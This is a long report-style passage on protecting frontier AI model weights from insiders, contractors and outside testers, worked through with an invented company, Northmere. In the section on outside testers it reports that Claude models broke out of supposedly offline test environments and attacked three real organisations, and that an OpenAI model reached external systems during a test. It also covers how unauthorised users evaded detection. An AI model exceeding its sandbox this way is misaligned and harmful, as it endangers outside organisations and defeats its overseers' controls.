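The draft standard requires hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even if an intruder controls the software undetected. A software limit is easier to install, but an administrator may be able to raise it, and anyone who can do that belongs on the access list. In May 2025 Anthropic called its egress controls "preliminary". It hoped eventually to set the limits low enough that a thief would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. It said that setting limits had already forced it to learn how data left its systems, which helped it detect attacks.

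An egress limit doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building. Under the draft standard, any transfer above the limit goes by encrypted physical media, so those shipments need two people and their own record. The limit also doesn't protect a copy on a customer's premises or a checkpoint that the first search missed, and it doesn't prevent sabotage. Someone can still train an imitation on the model's answers, because the limit lets those through. It doesn't protect research know-how either, since a few lines of code would fit under any limit that let staff send email.

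### How far the published programmes go

In 2025, Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls aimed at most attackers short of a state that specifically targets the company. Its document covers "basic insiders", who have neither standing access to the systems that process weights nor the ability to request temporary access. It excludes anyone who has such access or can request it, and calls them "sophisticated insiders" regardless of skill. On those definitions, all 40 people on Northmere's final list would fall outside the standard, as would most of the original 600. This gives a company another reason to reduce access, because the other controls are designed to stop people who no longer have it.

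Anthropic also wrote that it was still working to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways around them. In a post published with the document, it promised to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

OpenAI has published less about access to its weights. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) reports that in August 2026, after an unreleased model reached external systems during a test, the company said it was tightening sandboxing (isolating software under test), network access and permissions across its research systems. These restrictions should also help against human insiders, who can't use an agent's permissions once they have been removed.

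Three people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that it had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools such as its sandboxes, which employees often modified. OpenAI replied that it now does. It also says its "code red" security sprint covered hundreds of systems, and it has announced another sprint. Brockman described the aim as systems in which a catastrophe would require several independent controls to fail at once. That is the right aim, but neither his post nor Anthropic's document gives the number of people who can reach the weights, which would be the most useful figure for an outsider.

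RAND's 2026 report on SL3 contains 262 controls, which RAND adapted from NIST's catalogue to address 31 attack routes that it considers highly feasible. It designed them so that companies could introduce them gradually over six to 12 months. SL3 is the first level meant to withstand insiders, so it is the natural target for a company like Northmere. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3, and that some were well behind. She said this was her own estimate and that no company had published its level. The estimate is now well over a year old.

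The draft SL5 standard covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. It would put the weights in "Weight Enclaves", each inside a single facility, on a network with no outside connections. Only tested and cryptographically signed code could run there, and nobody could program interactively. Only the most thoroughly vetted staff could enter the surrounding area without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present at all times. The Task Force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put all this in place within six months of deciding to. Northmere's researchers would lose far more than an hour a week to the ban on interactive work. The Task Force acknowledges that some requirements depart sharply from current practice and asks AI companies to help make them workable.

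### Reviewing the list

Without reviews, Northmere's list would soon grow again. If managers approved ten exceptions a month and nobody removed any, the list would grow from 40 people to 160 in a year. Each exception would have a good reason, such as an outage, a new product or a researcher's deadline.

Northmere therefore makes removal the default. A place on the list expires after three months unless a manager renews it by naming the task that requires it. A person who changes jobs comes off the list the same day and has to apply again. Thiergart and colleagues require a yearly review of how sensitive each position is, and another whenever its duties or access change significantly. That schedule seems reasonable for reviewing sensitivity, but a year is too long to leave an unused permission in place.

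Every quarter, Northmere also repeats the search for copies, because a new checkpoint in the wrong folder can give hundreds of people access without anyone changing a permission. It also checks agents and service accounts, and retraces the chains of indirect access from the beginning. An employee outside the team that grants access does this work, so that the team doesn't review its own decisions.

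## Screening, supporting and parting with staff

Northmere can tell from its short access list which jobs matter most, but it still has to decide whom to trust with them. Suppose it is hiring a storage administrator, Dana, who will work mostly from home and could become one of the 40 people allowed to request access to weights.

### Confirming who the applicant is

Before Northmere looks into Dana's past, it needs to confirm that the person on the video call is Dana. North Korean IT workers take remote jobs at foreign companies under false or stolen names, mostly to earn wages for their government. In July 2025 an American judge sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who helped them, to 102 months in prison. According to the Justice Department, her scheme used 68 stolen identities, reached 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. Chapman kept the companies' laptops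 at her home, so workers overseas appeared to be logging in from the United States.

KnowBe4, a company that trains other firms' staff to spot deception, hired one of these workers in 2024 as a software engineer for its internal AI team. By its own account, it held four video interviews and checked the applicant's background and references. The applicant had altered a stock photograph with AI and was using a real American's identity, so the background check came back clean. KnowBe4's security staff noticed malicious software on the new employee's laptop soon after it arrived and cut the laptop off that evening.

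Northmere can check identity remotely by comparing a live image of the applicant's face with an official document. This is cheap and suits most of its jobs, but it becomes less reliable as software for faking faces improves. Meeting the applicant in person takes a flight and a day, but an impostor would have to send someone who resembles both the document and the person in the interviews, and who can discuss the work. The flight is worth paying for with anyone who might reach the weights. Northmere hands Dana her laptop in person and phones her former employers on numbers it found itself.

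None of this would stop an intelligence service from planting someone who applies under her own name with a real degree.

### What a background check can find

A background check compares applicants' claims with records. It can reveal an invented job, a false degree, a conviction or, where the law allows, serious debt, but not an undetected crime or a later event such as a divorce. Nothing public suggests that an ordinary check would have excluded Ding, Li or Alfozan. Aviv Nahum said in a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint that companies traditionally verify someone's identity and then trust what the person does, so they can miss threats that develop over time. Nahum's start-up sells tools for detecting insider risk, which gives him a commercial interest in this claim, but Wei's case supports it.

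The law also limits how employers may screen applicants. Most employers in California must make a conditional offer before they ask about convictions. Federal law bars most private employers from giving applicants polygraph tests, whose accuracy is disputed. If an employer pays an outside firm to investigate an applicant's character, California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) requires the employer to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the applicant ask for a copy of the report.

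This last right is a problem for counterintelligence. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites Senate testimony by Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage. He said the Act can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because it would let candidates see counterintelligence assessments that should be kept from them. The article suggests that Congress could override the procedural rules for a few sensitive AI jobs. That would help, but an applicant whom an investigator has confused with someone of the same name can correct the mistake only if she sees the report.

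### Grading the checks by access

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues would give every position one of five sensitivity levels, based on how close it is to the most capable models and the systems that protect them. Staff at all five levels would fill in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances but limited to sources that a private company can lawfully consult.

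| Sensitivity level | Checks | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Disclosure form and baseline checks | Confidentiality agreement; acknowledges monitoring |
| 3 | Deeper than at levels 1 and 2 | Also reports foreign contacts; accepts limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Adds verified interviews with the employee and referees | Also notifies the company of travel; acknowledges the two-person rule |
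| 5 (custodians of weights) | As at level 4, with the most intensive monitoring | Also follows custodian protocols; accepts restrictions after leaving |

The limits on second jobs would have allowed Google to dismiss Ding solely for his work with two Chinese companies, but only once it found out about that work. Restrictions on staff after they leave will be harder to use, since California courts won't enforce agreements that stop people from working for a competitor.

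The draft would repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. The organisation that manages the internet's root key, which computers use to verify domain names, also has to trust a few people with a valuable secret. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2025), it checks their criminal history, professional references and financial records, and repeats the checks at least every five years. The draft's shorter intervals seem sensible for people who hold weights, but checking a marketing assistant every 18 months would use up effort and goodwill for very little benefit.

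Grading works best after a company has cut access. If a level 4 check takes investigators 20 hours, checking all 5,000 people at Northmere would take 100,000 hours, or a year's work for about 50 investigators. Northmere gives this check only to the 40 people on its list and the 60 administrators who would have a route to the weights if the chips' isolation failed. Those 100 checks take 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one investigator.

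### Whether the government can do the vetting

Government investigators can consult records that no private firm can, including intelligence files, but an AI company usually can't have them vet its staff. According to RAND, a candidate for a US security clearance first needs a conditional job offer and a sponsor. A company with a classified contract can get clearances for employees who need classified information to do the work, but an administrator who looks after commercial weights doesn't need such information. Britain similarly limits national security vetting to people in government service and its supply chains, according to the UK government's *IPSA Policy* (2021).

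This may be changing in the United States. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, ordered defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days. These partnerships "may include" help with vetting personnel, but the memorandum doesn't give companies a right to it. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give companies only a recommendation about each person's access. This might reduce the conflict with California's law, but nobody at the company would be able to explain a refusal to the employee.

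Thiergart and colleagues call their five private screening levels the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but doubt that private vetting is enough for SL5. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* now sets out two paths, a formal government partnership and the private levels, and says the partnership gives the strongest assurance. Nevo's nuclear precedent, which has no equivalent for AI companies, lies somewhere between the two. Federal rules require the private companies that run American nuclear power plants to vet staff who have unescorted access, and let the companies check fingerprints against FBI records.

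### Foreign nationals

One argument for extra scrutiny of foreign staff is that their governments can pressure them. A government can threaten an employee's parents at home, or refuse to renew his passport, without the employer knowing. Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, said in Mint's *AI national security threat* that a spy doesn't need to steal a whole model, because a company's research plans and partners are also worth knowing. She wants more federal oversight of the industry and its foreign staff.

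But the companies could hardly work without these people. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. It also cites a finding that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China. If American companies turn such researchers away, some will work for competitors in China, which actively recruits them.

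On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to release Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access to them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

A company that excluded foreigners on its own initiative would probably break the law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars discrimination by national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars most employers from preferring citizens over refugees, people granted asylum and most permanent residents. Exceptions apply where a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship, but not where an employer is simply being cautious. Companies can also face discrimination claims over how they try to obey export rules. In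 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a Justice Department complaint that, among other things, it had demanded foreign passports from permanent residents.

Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country, so some jobs will need a licence. Just Security recommends using licences for those jobs and judging people by their contacts and conduct. It cites the rules for defence technology, under which companies screen for "substantive contacts", such as regular travel to certain countries, continuing business ties or contact with a government's agents. Those rules also mention continuing contact with a country's nationals. Read literally, that would include an employee's phone calls to his mother in Shanghai, so the screener has to ask what the contact involves.

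Nationality rules would also miss people. Export law generally treats permanent residents as US persons, so a rule based on it would not have covered Alfozan. The 209 spies Herbig studied were all Americans, so her data can't show whether foreigners are more or less likely to spy, but they do show that Northmere would need much the same safeguards if it hired only citizens. Northmere therefore gives everyone in the same job the same check, and offers confidential help to any employee whose relatives come under pressure. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* lists the unsettled question of what counts as an equivalent check for someone who has lived abroad.

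### The critical path

Dana passes her checks and starts work. The best-known account of how an honest employee might turn comes from Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, which the CIA's journal published in 2015. They describe four elements that tend to build up in roughly this order:

- **Predispositions**, such as a history of breaking rules, a drinking problem, or ties to an adversary.
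- **Stressors**, which can be personal, professional or financial.
- **Concerning behaviours** at work, such as security violations or constant arguments.
- **Poor responses by the organisation**, from ignoring the behaviour to a clumsy dismissal.

Few employees go through all four, and Shaw and Sellers stress that good management can take someone off the path at any stage. Thomas Dolce, a civilian employee of the US Army, told an interviewer that he did most of his spying after his mother's sudden death, during the three years when his wife was dying of cancer. A manager who knew about this could have offered him help.

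The evidence comes mainly from studies of people who were caught. Of 24 convicted American spies, 20 had difficulties with alcohol. Shaw and Sellers also cite a finding that 92% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work, such as a poor review or a quarrel, before they gave a foreign government protected information. In a study of attacks on computer systems, employers had already noticed concerning behaviour by 80% of offenders.

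These percentages are less useful than they sound because they have no comparison group. If 80% of ordinary employees also go through a bad review, a quarrel or something similar over the same period, learning that Dana had done so would raise the odds that she is a spy by only 15% (0.92 divided by 0.80). Hindsight can also make ordinary behavior look like a warning sign. Shaw and Sellers mention Ana Montes's summers with her family in Puerto Rico, a US territory, when they discuss travel as a warning sign.

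The model's developers have since begun to compare offenders with other people. In a pilot study, the average risk score was 14.8 for people known to be reliable, 27.0 for people referred for investigation, and 51.7 for known offenders. These results are encouraging, but investigators had presumably examined the offenders' lives in far more detail, which gave them more chances to find warning signs. The developers acknowledge that the model still needs full validation and may miss people who show no signs.

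The critical path is therefore more useful for helping people than for picking suspects. It would be particularly bad as a hiring test, because Shaw and Sellers include depression and anxiety among the predispositions, and the Americans with Disabilities Act bars employers from asking about such conditions before making an offer.

### Support, and the cost of suspicion

In 2016, Andrew Moore and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT insider-threat research centre studied whether treating staff well reduces harmful behaviour. They examined three insider incidents and ran a small survey of organisations that share information about insider threats. They looked at how engaged people are in their jobs, how connected they feel to colleagues, and how far they believe the organisation values and supports them (perceived organisational support). Of the three, perceived organisational support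 had the clearest link with less misbehaviour.

The researchers called this work exploratory, and it can't show that support caused the better behaviour. Frequent misbehaviour may make an organisation stricter, so the causation could run the other way. Respondents who think well of their employer may also remember fewer incidents. Still, the measures that increase support, such as fair reviews and managers who explain their decisions, are cheap and have other benefits, so the case for them doesn't depend on the survey alone.

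The UK government's *IPSA Accreditation Guide* (2021) requires contractors whose staff hold national security vetting to provide "aftercare", which includes welfare procedures as well as monitoring. Northmere might offer emergency loans and confidential counselling. The counsellors should tell the security team only about imminent danger, because otherwise staff in trouble will avoid them.

Suspicion can increase the risk. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer whose company dismissed him for spying on executives' messages. Several years later he launched hacking attacks on the company. He said he did it because security staff had humiliated him. He had an interest in blaming someone else, and he had already abused his position, but the company would have lost nothing by dismissing him politely.

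The same thing can happen to someone innocent. Suppose Dana downloads a large diagnostic file and an investigator questions her as though she were a thief. She becomes angry, stops talking to her team and complains about management. If Northmere's programme counts withdrawal and complaints as warning signs, her risk score goes up and she attracts more scrutiny, even though the questioning made her disgruntled. Moore and colleagues warned that relying too heavily on constraint, monitoring and punishment can make the threat worse in this way.

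*Insider Threat* proposes an alternative called No Dark Corners, in which colleagues look out for problems in their own teams and specialist watchers play a smaller part. Shaw and Sellers cite one study that supports this. In 31% of insider attacks on financial companies' systems, someone else had specific information about the insider's plans, and in 64% of those cases that person was a coworker. So in about one attack in five, a colleague could have warned the company. But if colleagues reported each other over trivial matters, the team would be no happier than it would be under surveillance.

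This balance will matter more as the companies hire people from professions where suspicion is routine. OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Former intelligence officers bring valuable knowledge of how intelligence services recruit insiders, but their former employers had powers over staff that an AI company lacks.

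### Reporting an approach

In July 2020 a Russian named Egor Kriuchkov contacted an employee of Tesla's battery factory in Nevada and flew to the United States to see him. According to the FBI's complaint, he took the employee and some friends on a trip to Lake Tahoe, paid for everything and avoided appearing in photographs. He then offered the employee money to put malicious software on Tesla's network, so that his associates could steal data and demand a ransom. The offer began at $500,000 and rose to $1 million.

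The employee told Tesla, which told the FBI. The employee kept meeting Kriuchkov while agents recorded their conversations. The FBI arrested Kriuchkov in August as he tried to leave the country. He pleaded guilty in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to the ten months he had already spent in custody.

The public record doesn't show why the employee came forward, but several things must have made it easier. Kriuchkov asked for something plainly criminal, so the employee didn't have to wonder whether he was overreacting. The employee hadn't yet done anything he needed to hide. Tesla took him seriously, and investigators treated him as a witness. Wei also told someone, but only a friend in the Navy. If the friend had known whom to call, and had expected a sympathetic answer, the case might have ended in its second week.

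Most outsiders who approach AI staff will be less explicit than Kriuchkov. A consulting firm may offer Dana a generous fee for advice and ask odd questions about storage. Northmere therefore asks staff to report any outsider who offers money or favours and shows an interest in their access, even if the offer seems innocent. Staff report to one named person, who replies within a day.

Northmere also promises not to punish anyone who reports late or has already accepted a dinner. Penalties for reporting foreign contacts late can keep people quiet. An employee who hesitated for two weeks would be admitting an offence by speaking up, and a recruiter could use that against her. The promise can't cover someone who has already handed over files, though Northmere should still treat someone who confesses more leniently than someone who is caught.

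When someone makes a report, the company needs to know which government office to call. Nevo wants clear protocols for AI staff who receive threats or notice suspicious activity. He also thinks people who could single-handedly undermine important systems may one day need special protection.

### Lawful whistleblowing

Some employees will take information outside the company because they think the company is doing something dangerous or illegal. Whether this is lawful depends largely on whom they tell and what they hand over. Suppose Dana finds that Northmere has left a checkpoint of a dangerous model in an unsecured folder and told regulators it was secure. She can report this to the authorities with a description and perhaps a screenshot. She doesn't need to copy the checkpoint, and posting it online would cause the harm she was warning about.

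California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, protects frontier developers' employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against these employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists, and can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made a report monthly updates on the company's response.

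A storage administrator may fall outside that definition. An older California law protects employees more generally when they report suspected legal violations to a government agency or a supervisor. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act also gives people immunity from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected legal violation.

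None of these laws gives staff a general right to publish a company's secrets. SB 53's list of recipients doesn't mention outside evaluators such as METR. Korbak said he lost his job at OpenAI for talking to METR. Other laws might apply to such a conversation, but a company can avoid much of the uncertainty by writing down what staff may tell each evaluator.

A board committee runs Northmere's whistleblowing channel, and the insider-risk team is kept out of it. The team may investigate how a weight file left the company, but it may not try to find out who complained. Staff will stop using the channel if they think a complaint will put them under investigation.

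### Leaving

Two years later Dana accepts a job at a competitor. People who plan to leave have a motive to take their work with them, and they know they will soon lose access. Ding and Li both allegedly copied files in the two weeks before they resigned. CERT's researchers found the same pattern among convicted thieves of intellectual property, many of whom took material within a month of leaving. Some of this pattern may arise because companies often examine a leaver's laptop but seldom examine anyone else's.

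Dismissal carries a different risk, sabotage. Shaw and Sellers cite a finding that, in one study, dismissed employees committed more than 80% of the sabotage of critical-infrastructure computer systems. A working password is more useful to someone who has just been dismissed than knowledge of a model's architecture.

Cutting off Dana's access on the day she resigns is therefore sensible but may come too late. Northmere removes her that day from the list of people who can request weights, and reviews her large transfers and unusual requests over the previous 90 days. If 15% of staff leave each year, Northmere has 750 departures, but only about six of them come from the list of 40. Northmere can easily spend a full day reviewing each of those six. For most of the other 744, closing their accounts and collecting their equipment is enough.

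Northmere could also send Dana home on full pay for her notice period. This makes sense if she has access that the company can't remove quickly, or if it has a specific concern about her. Otherwise, she can spend her notice documenting the storage systems, without access to the weights. Sending her home would deprive her colleagues of a proper handover and lead other staff to think the company regards leavers as thieves. Staff who expect to be sent home will copy what they want before they say they are leaving.

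When Northmere dismisses someone, it closes their accounts during the meeting, including any service accounts and AI agents they control. It changes any shared passwords they knew. A manager they know leads the meeting and gives the reason, and they get time to collect their things. A guard may wait nearby, but only if there has been a threat.

At the final meeting, a departing employee should confirm in writing that they have returned everything, and the company should tell them which obligations continue. The document should also say that they remain free to report wrongdoing to the authorities. Until May 2024, OpenAI made the mistake of asking departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, under terms that let it cancel their vested shares if they refused. It dropped the terms after the news site Vox reported them, but by then some former staff had become well-informed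 critics of the company.

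## Controlling the access of contractors, suppliers and outside testers

Northmere could interview Dana, help her through a bad year and close her accounts on the day she resigned, but it can do little of this with people who work for someone else. Most of its contractors, all its suppliers' staff and the outside testers who examine its models have other employers, who choose them, pay them and decide how much to tell Northmere when something goes wrong.

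### Claude Mythos Preview and the Mercor breach

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It offered the model to a limited number of organisations, including Apple, Amazon and Cisco. A few people in a private online forum gained access the same day and kept using it regularly, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026).

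Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person familiar with the matter, documents, and screenshots and a live demonstration from the group. According to Bloomberg, the members met on Discord, a chat service, to look for unreleased AI models. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had genuine permissions. The group combined these permissions with a guess at the model's online location, based on information from a recent breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. The group also claimed access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

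According to The Next Web, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", and said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that environment. The claims about the contractor's role, the link to Mercor and the other models come from Bloomberg's reporting.

Other outlets differ slightly on how the group got in. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group used the contractor's login. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the contractor got into the model and then opened it to colleagues. Fortune (2026) says only that the contractor's membership was part of how the group got in. The safeguard needed to prevent a repeat depends on what happened.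 If the contractor lent out a login, Anthropic needed to tie that login to one person and one device. If the contractor's own account could reach a model it was never meant to, its permissions were too broad.

The group had only black-box access, and nobody has reported that it took the weights. It requested harmless things such as simple websites and avoided cybersecurity to reduce the risk of detection, according to ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026). A system that flagged only dangerous requests would have missed the group. As of late November 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have published its investigation's findings, and no prosecution is publicly known.

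The Mercor breach began with another supplier. According to Tom's Hardware, a group called TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, an open-source tool that Mercor used, and a second group, Lapsus$, exploited this to breach Mercor. The attackers allegedly took about 4 terabytes of data, including recruits' personal information. Mercor also handled data from AI developers. Meta paused its contracts with the company, and several groups of people sued it. Tom's Hardware also reports that LiteLLM had allegedly relied on fake security certifications from its own supplier, Delve. Fake certifications don't give attackers access, but they may lead customers to check a supplier less carefully.

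If Bloomberg's source is right, the useful part of that data was how Anthropic named its earlier models. Few companies would guard their naming conventions closely. Northmere should assume that outsiders can guess where a model is, and make sure that only people with specific permission can use it.

### Bribed staff at suppliers

Nobody is reported to have paid the contractor in the Mythos case, but in two finance cases from 2025, someone did pay a supplier's junior staff.

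Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed overseas support agents to copy customer records. The breach affected 69,461 customers. The agents took names, addresses and identity documents from some of them, but no passwords. The criminals wanted to use the records to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over their money. They also demanded $20 million from Coinbase to keep quiet. Coinbase refused, offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest, and estimated that the breach would cost it between $180 million and $400 million.

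Some of the agents worked in India for TaskUs, an outsourcing company. Customers who sued TaskUs allege that one employee photographed customer records with her phone for $200 a picture. Such a theft would leave little trace in any computer log.

C&M Software connects smaller Brazilian banks to the central bank's payment systems. In June 2025 thieves used its connections to take money from several institutions. One of them, BMP, lost 541 million reais, about $100 million, and press estimates of the total reached 800 million reais. São Paulo police arrested an IT employee of C&M. They said he had admitted receiving 15,000 reais, about $2,700, of which 5,000 was for selling his login and 10,000 was for later entering commands for the thieves. He reportedly told them that a stranger who already knew about his job had approached him outside a bar.

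Neither method would work for stealing a file as large as a model's weights, though a bribed contractor could still supply a login. These two cases became known because the losses were so large, so they don't show how many support agents refuse bribes. They do suggest that the size of a bribe depends little on what the employee can access. Coinbase responded partly by opening a support centre in the United States. Better-paid agents may cost more to bribe, but removing records from their screens would protect customers more reliably.

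### LLaMA and Miqu

Meta and Mistral lost control of weights by giving copies to people outside their companies. In February 2023, Meta announced its LLaMA model and sent the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted the complete model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. That June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how the leak had happened.

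*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, classifies the LLaMA leak as accidental exposure because Meta had not meant to publish the model and had protected it badly. That fits Meta's part in the leak, but whoever uploaded the file presumably did so on purpose.

In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said it was an old Mistral model leaked by an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer. The leaked copy was compressed and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a copy's source. A watermark may discourage a recipient who knows about it, but it doesn't prevent copying.

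Meta and Mistral were both fairly relaxed about the models that leaked. Meta let anyone download the next version of LLaMA a few months later, and Mistral had already released other models openly. A company with a more dangerous model shouldn't be reassured by how little the leaks harmed them, and should let outsiders use its weights without sending them a copy.

### RUSI's framework for outside testers

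Hurel and colleagues tried to work out how developers can do this for outside testers, who examine a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. They held three workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts, some from leading developers. Google supported the project, and the report carries a notice that its views are not necessarily Google's. Google would have to follow any rules based on the report, so it has an interest in what they require, but the framework doesn't obviously favour developers.

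The report's summary refers to six types of tester access. The main text describes seven, and the matrix of access against risk has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation data. The matrix is the most useful version for deciding what access to grant.

| Type of access | Examples of what the tester reaches | Risks rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | The model's answers | Safety bypass |
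| Reading internals | Weights, values inside the model | Model theft; accidental exposure |
| Changing internals | Fine-tuning, safety controls | Model manipulation; safety bypass; weaponisation; access persistence |
| Configuration | Standing instructions and settings | None |
| Training data | Samples, methods | Capability reconstruction; accidental exposure |
| Evaluation data and results | Known weaknesses | Accidental exposure |
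| Environment and tools | Network access, API credentials | Access persistence |
| Computing infrastructure | Servers and network design | Credential compromise; access persistence |

The seven risk categories are model theft, capability reconstruction, model manipulation, safety bypass, accidental exposure, credential compromise and access persistence. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about a developer's methods to build a similar model. Access persistence means someone can still get in after their permission should have ended. Hurel and colleagues treat weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible result of the other seven, but give it its own column in the matrix.

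A type of access is rated high for an attack if it is a main means of carrying out the attack, which would be much harder without it, medium if it helps noticeably but isn't a main means, and low if it helps only indirectly. Permission to read the weights is therefore rated high for model theft. Permission to send queries is rated medium because "theft" here includes training an imitation on a model's answers. This rating doesn't mean that a tester who can only send queries has a moderate chance of taking the weights.

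The ratings measure how much the access contributes to an attack, not how likely the attack is or how much damage it would do, so adding them up isn't a sound way to compare two testers. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and expect to revise them.

The report also lists technical, procedural and contractual controls for weaponisation and six of the seven risks, and assigns responsibility for each of the resulting 21 groups. The developer alone is responsible for eight groups and shares the other 13 with the tester. Its eight include all the technical controls, such as protected hardware for the weights and credentials that expire automatically. The shared controls include screening staff, reviewing logs, destroying data and reporting breaches. The report lists no separate controls for model manipulation, although it is one of the main dangers of letting a tester change a model. Confining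 any fine-tuning to an isolated system, which the report recommends to guard against safety bypass, would also help with this.

When a lab and an outside tester share responsibility for a security control, each may assume the other has checked it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models' prompts stated that they had no access to the internet, but a misconfiguration involving the testing company Irregular had left them able to reach it (Hamit, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Anthropic's IPO filing attributes the error to its testing partner, which had instructions to disable internet access (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*).

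Anthropic found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 records of test runs. In August, it found a fourth incident, dating from January, in records the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. All four incidents happened in environments built by the same partner, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

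Nobody lost any weights in these incidents, in which the models attacked outsiders. But a testing company that wrongly believes an environment is cut off from the internet could make the same mistake with one that contains weights. The models' behaviour also contributed to the incidents. Anthropic at first called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developer intends). By the end of August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to both.

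Anthropic said in July that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone." It now requires outside testers to use sealed environments, to try to break out of them, and to monitor the models continuously, according to Business Today's *Anthropic resumes Claude testing after real world hacks*. Northmere takes the same approach to the 13 joint groups of controls. It names one person at each company who is responsible for each control, and its own security staff try to get data out of a tester's environment before any test begins.

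### Three weeks of white-box access

Suppose Alder, an invented testing company, wants white-box access to Northmere's next model for three weeks before release. Its four researchers would study the model's activations as it answers, and fine-tune it to see whether dangerous abilities come back. Queries alone wouldn't be enough. Hurel and colleagues cite research by Stephen Casper and others arguing that black-box tests can mislead testers about why a model behaves as it does.

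Northmere could bring the researchers into a supervised room. They would leave their phones outside and work on terminals connected only to the systems that hold the weights. Two Northmere employees would watch them for eight hours a day over 15 working days, a total of 240 hours. With 40 hours of preparation, the staff time would cost $42,000 at $150 an hour, and travel would cost Northmere another $32,000. A researcher could still remember a research idea. Someone who smuggled in a phone could photograph the screen, but at 5,000 characters per screen, copying a terabyte would take 200 million photographs.

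In a remote secure environment, the weights stay in Northmere's storage while Alder's researchers work from their own office, sending in code and getting results back through an interface. Northmere already has such an interface for its own staff, and making it safe for outsiders would take 600 hours of work, costing $90,000. Each test would then take 100 hours of support and log review, costing $15,000. If Northmere lets 1 gigabyte out a day, a thief who used the whole allowance for 21 days would get 2.1% of a one-terabyte model. The main weakness is that Northmere can't see who is using the interface in Alder's office.

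Northmere could also run the tests itself. Alder would write them, and two Northmere engineers would spend three weeks running them, at a cost of $36,000. No outsider would have access to the weights. But Northmere would see every test in advance, choose which version of the model to run it on, and report the results to Alder. Alder would have to ask Northmere to investigate any surprising result.

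| | Supervised room | Remote secure environment | Northmere runs the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risk that remains | Leaked know-how; bored supervisors | Borrowed or stolen logins; flaws in the interface | Northmere's own staff |
| Cost of first test | $74,000 | $105,000 | $36,000 |
| Cost of each later test | $74,000 | $15,000 | $36,000 |
| Independence of the result | High | High, if the interface allows every test Alder wants | Low |

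These costs are made up, but the pattern is probably realistic. The remote environment is expensive to build but cheap to reuse. It costs less than the room from the second test onwards, and less than having Northmere run the tests from the fifth. Northmere expects to test several models a year, so it should build the remote environment. If Alder needs to do something the interface doesn't allow, its researchers can spend two or three days in the room. Any version of the model that they fine-tune stays on Northmere's systems, and Northmere deletes it at the end.

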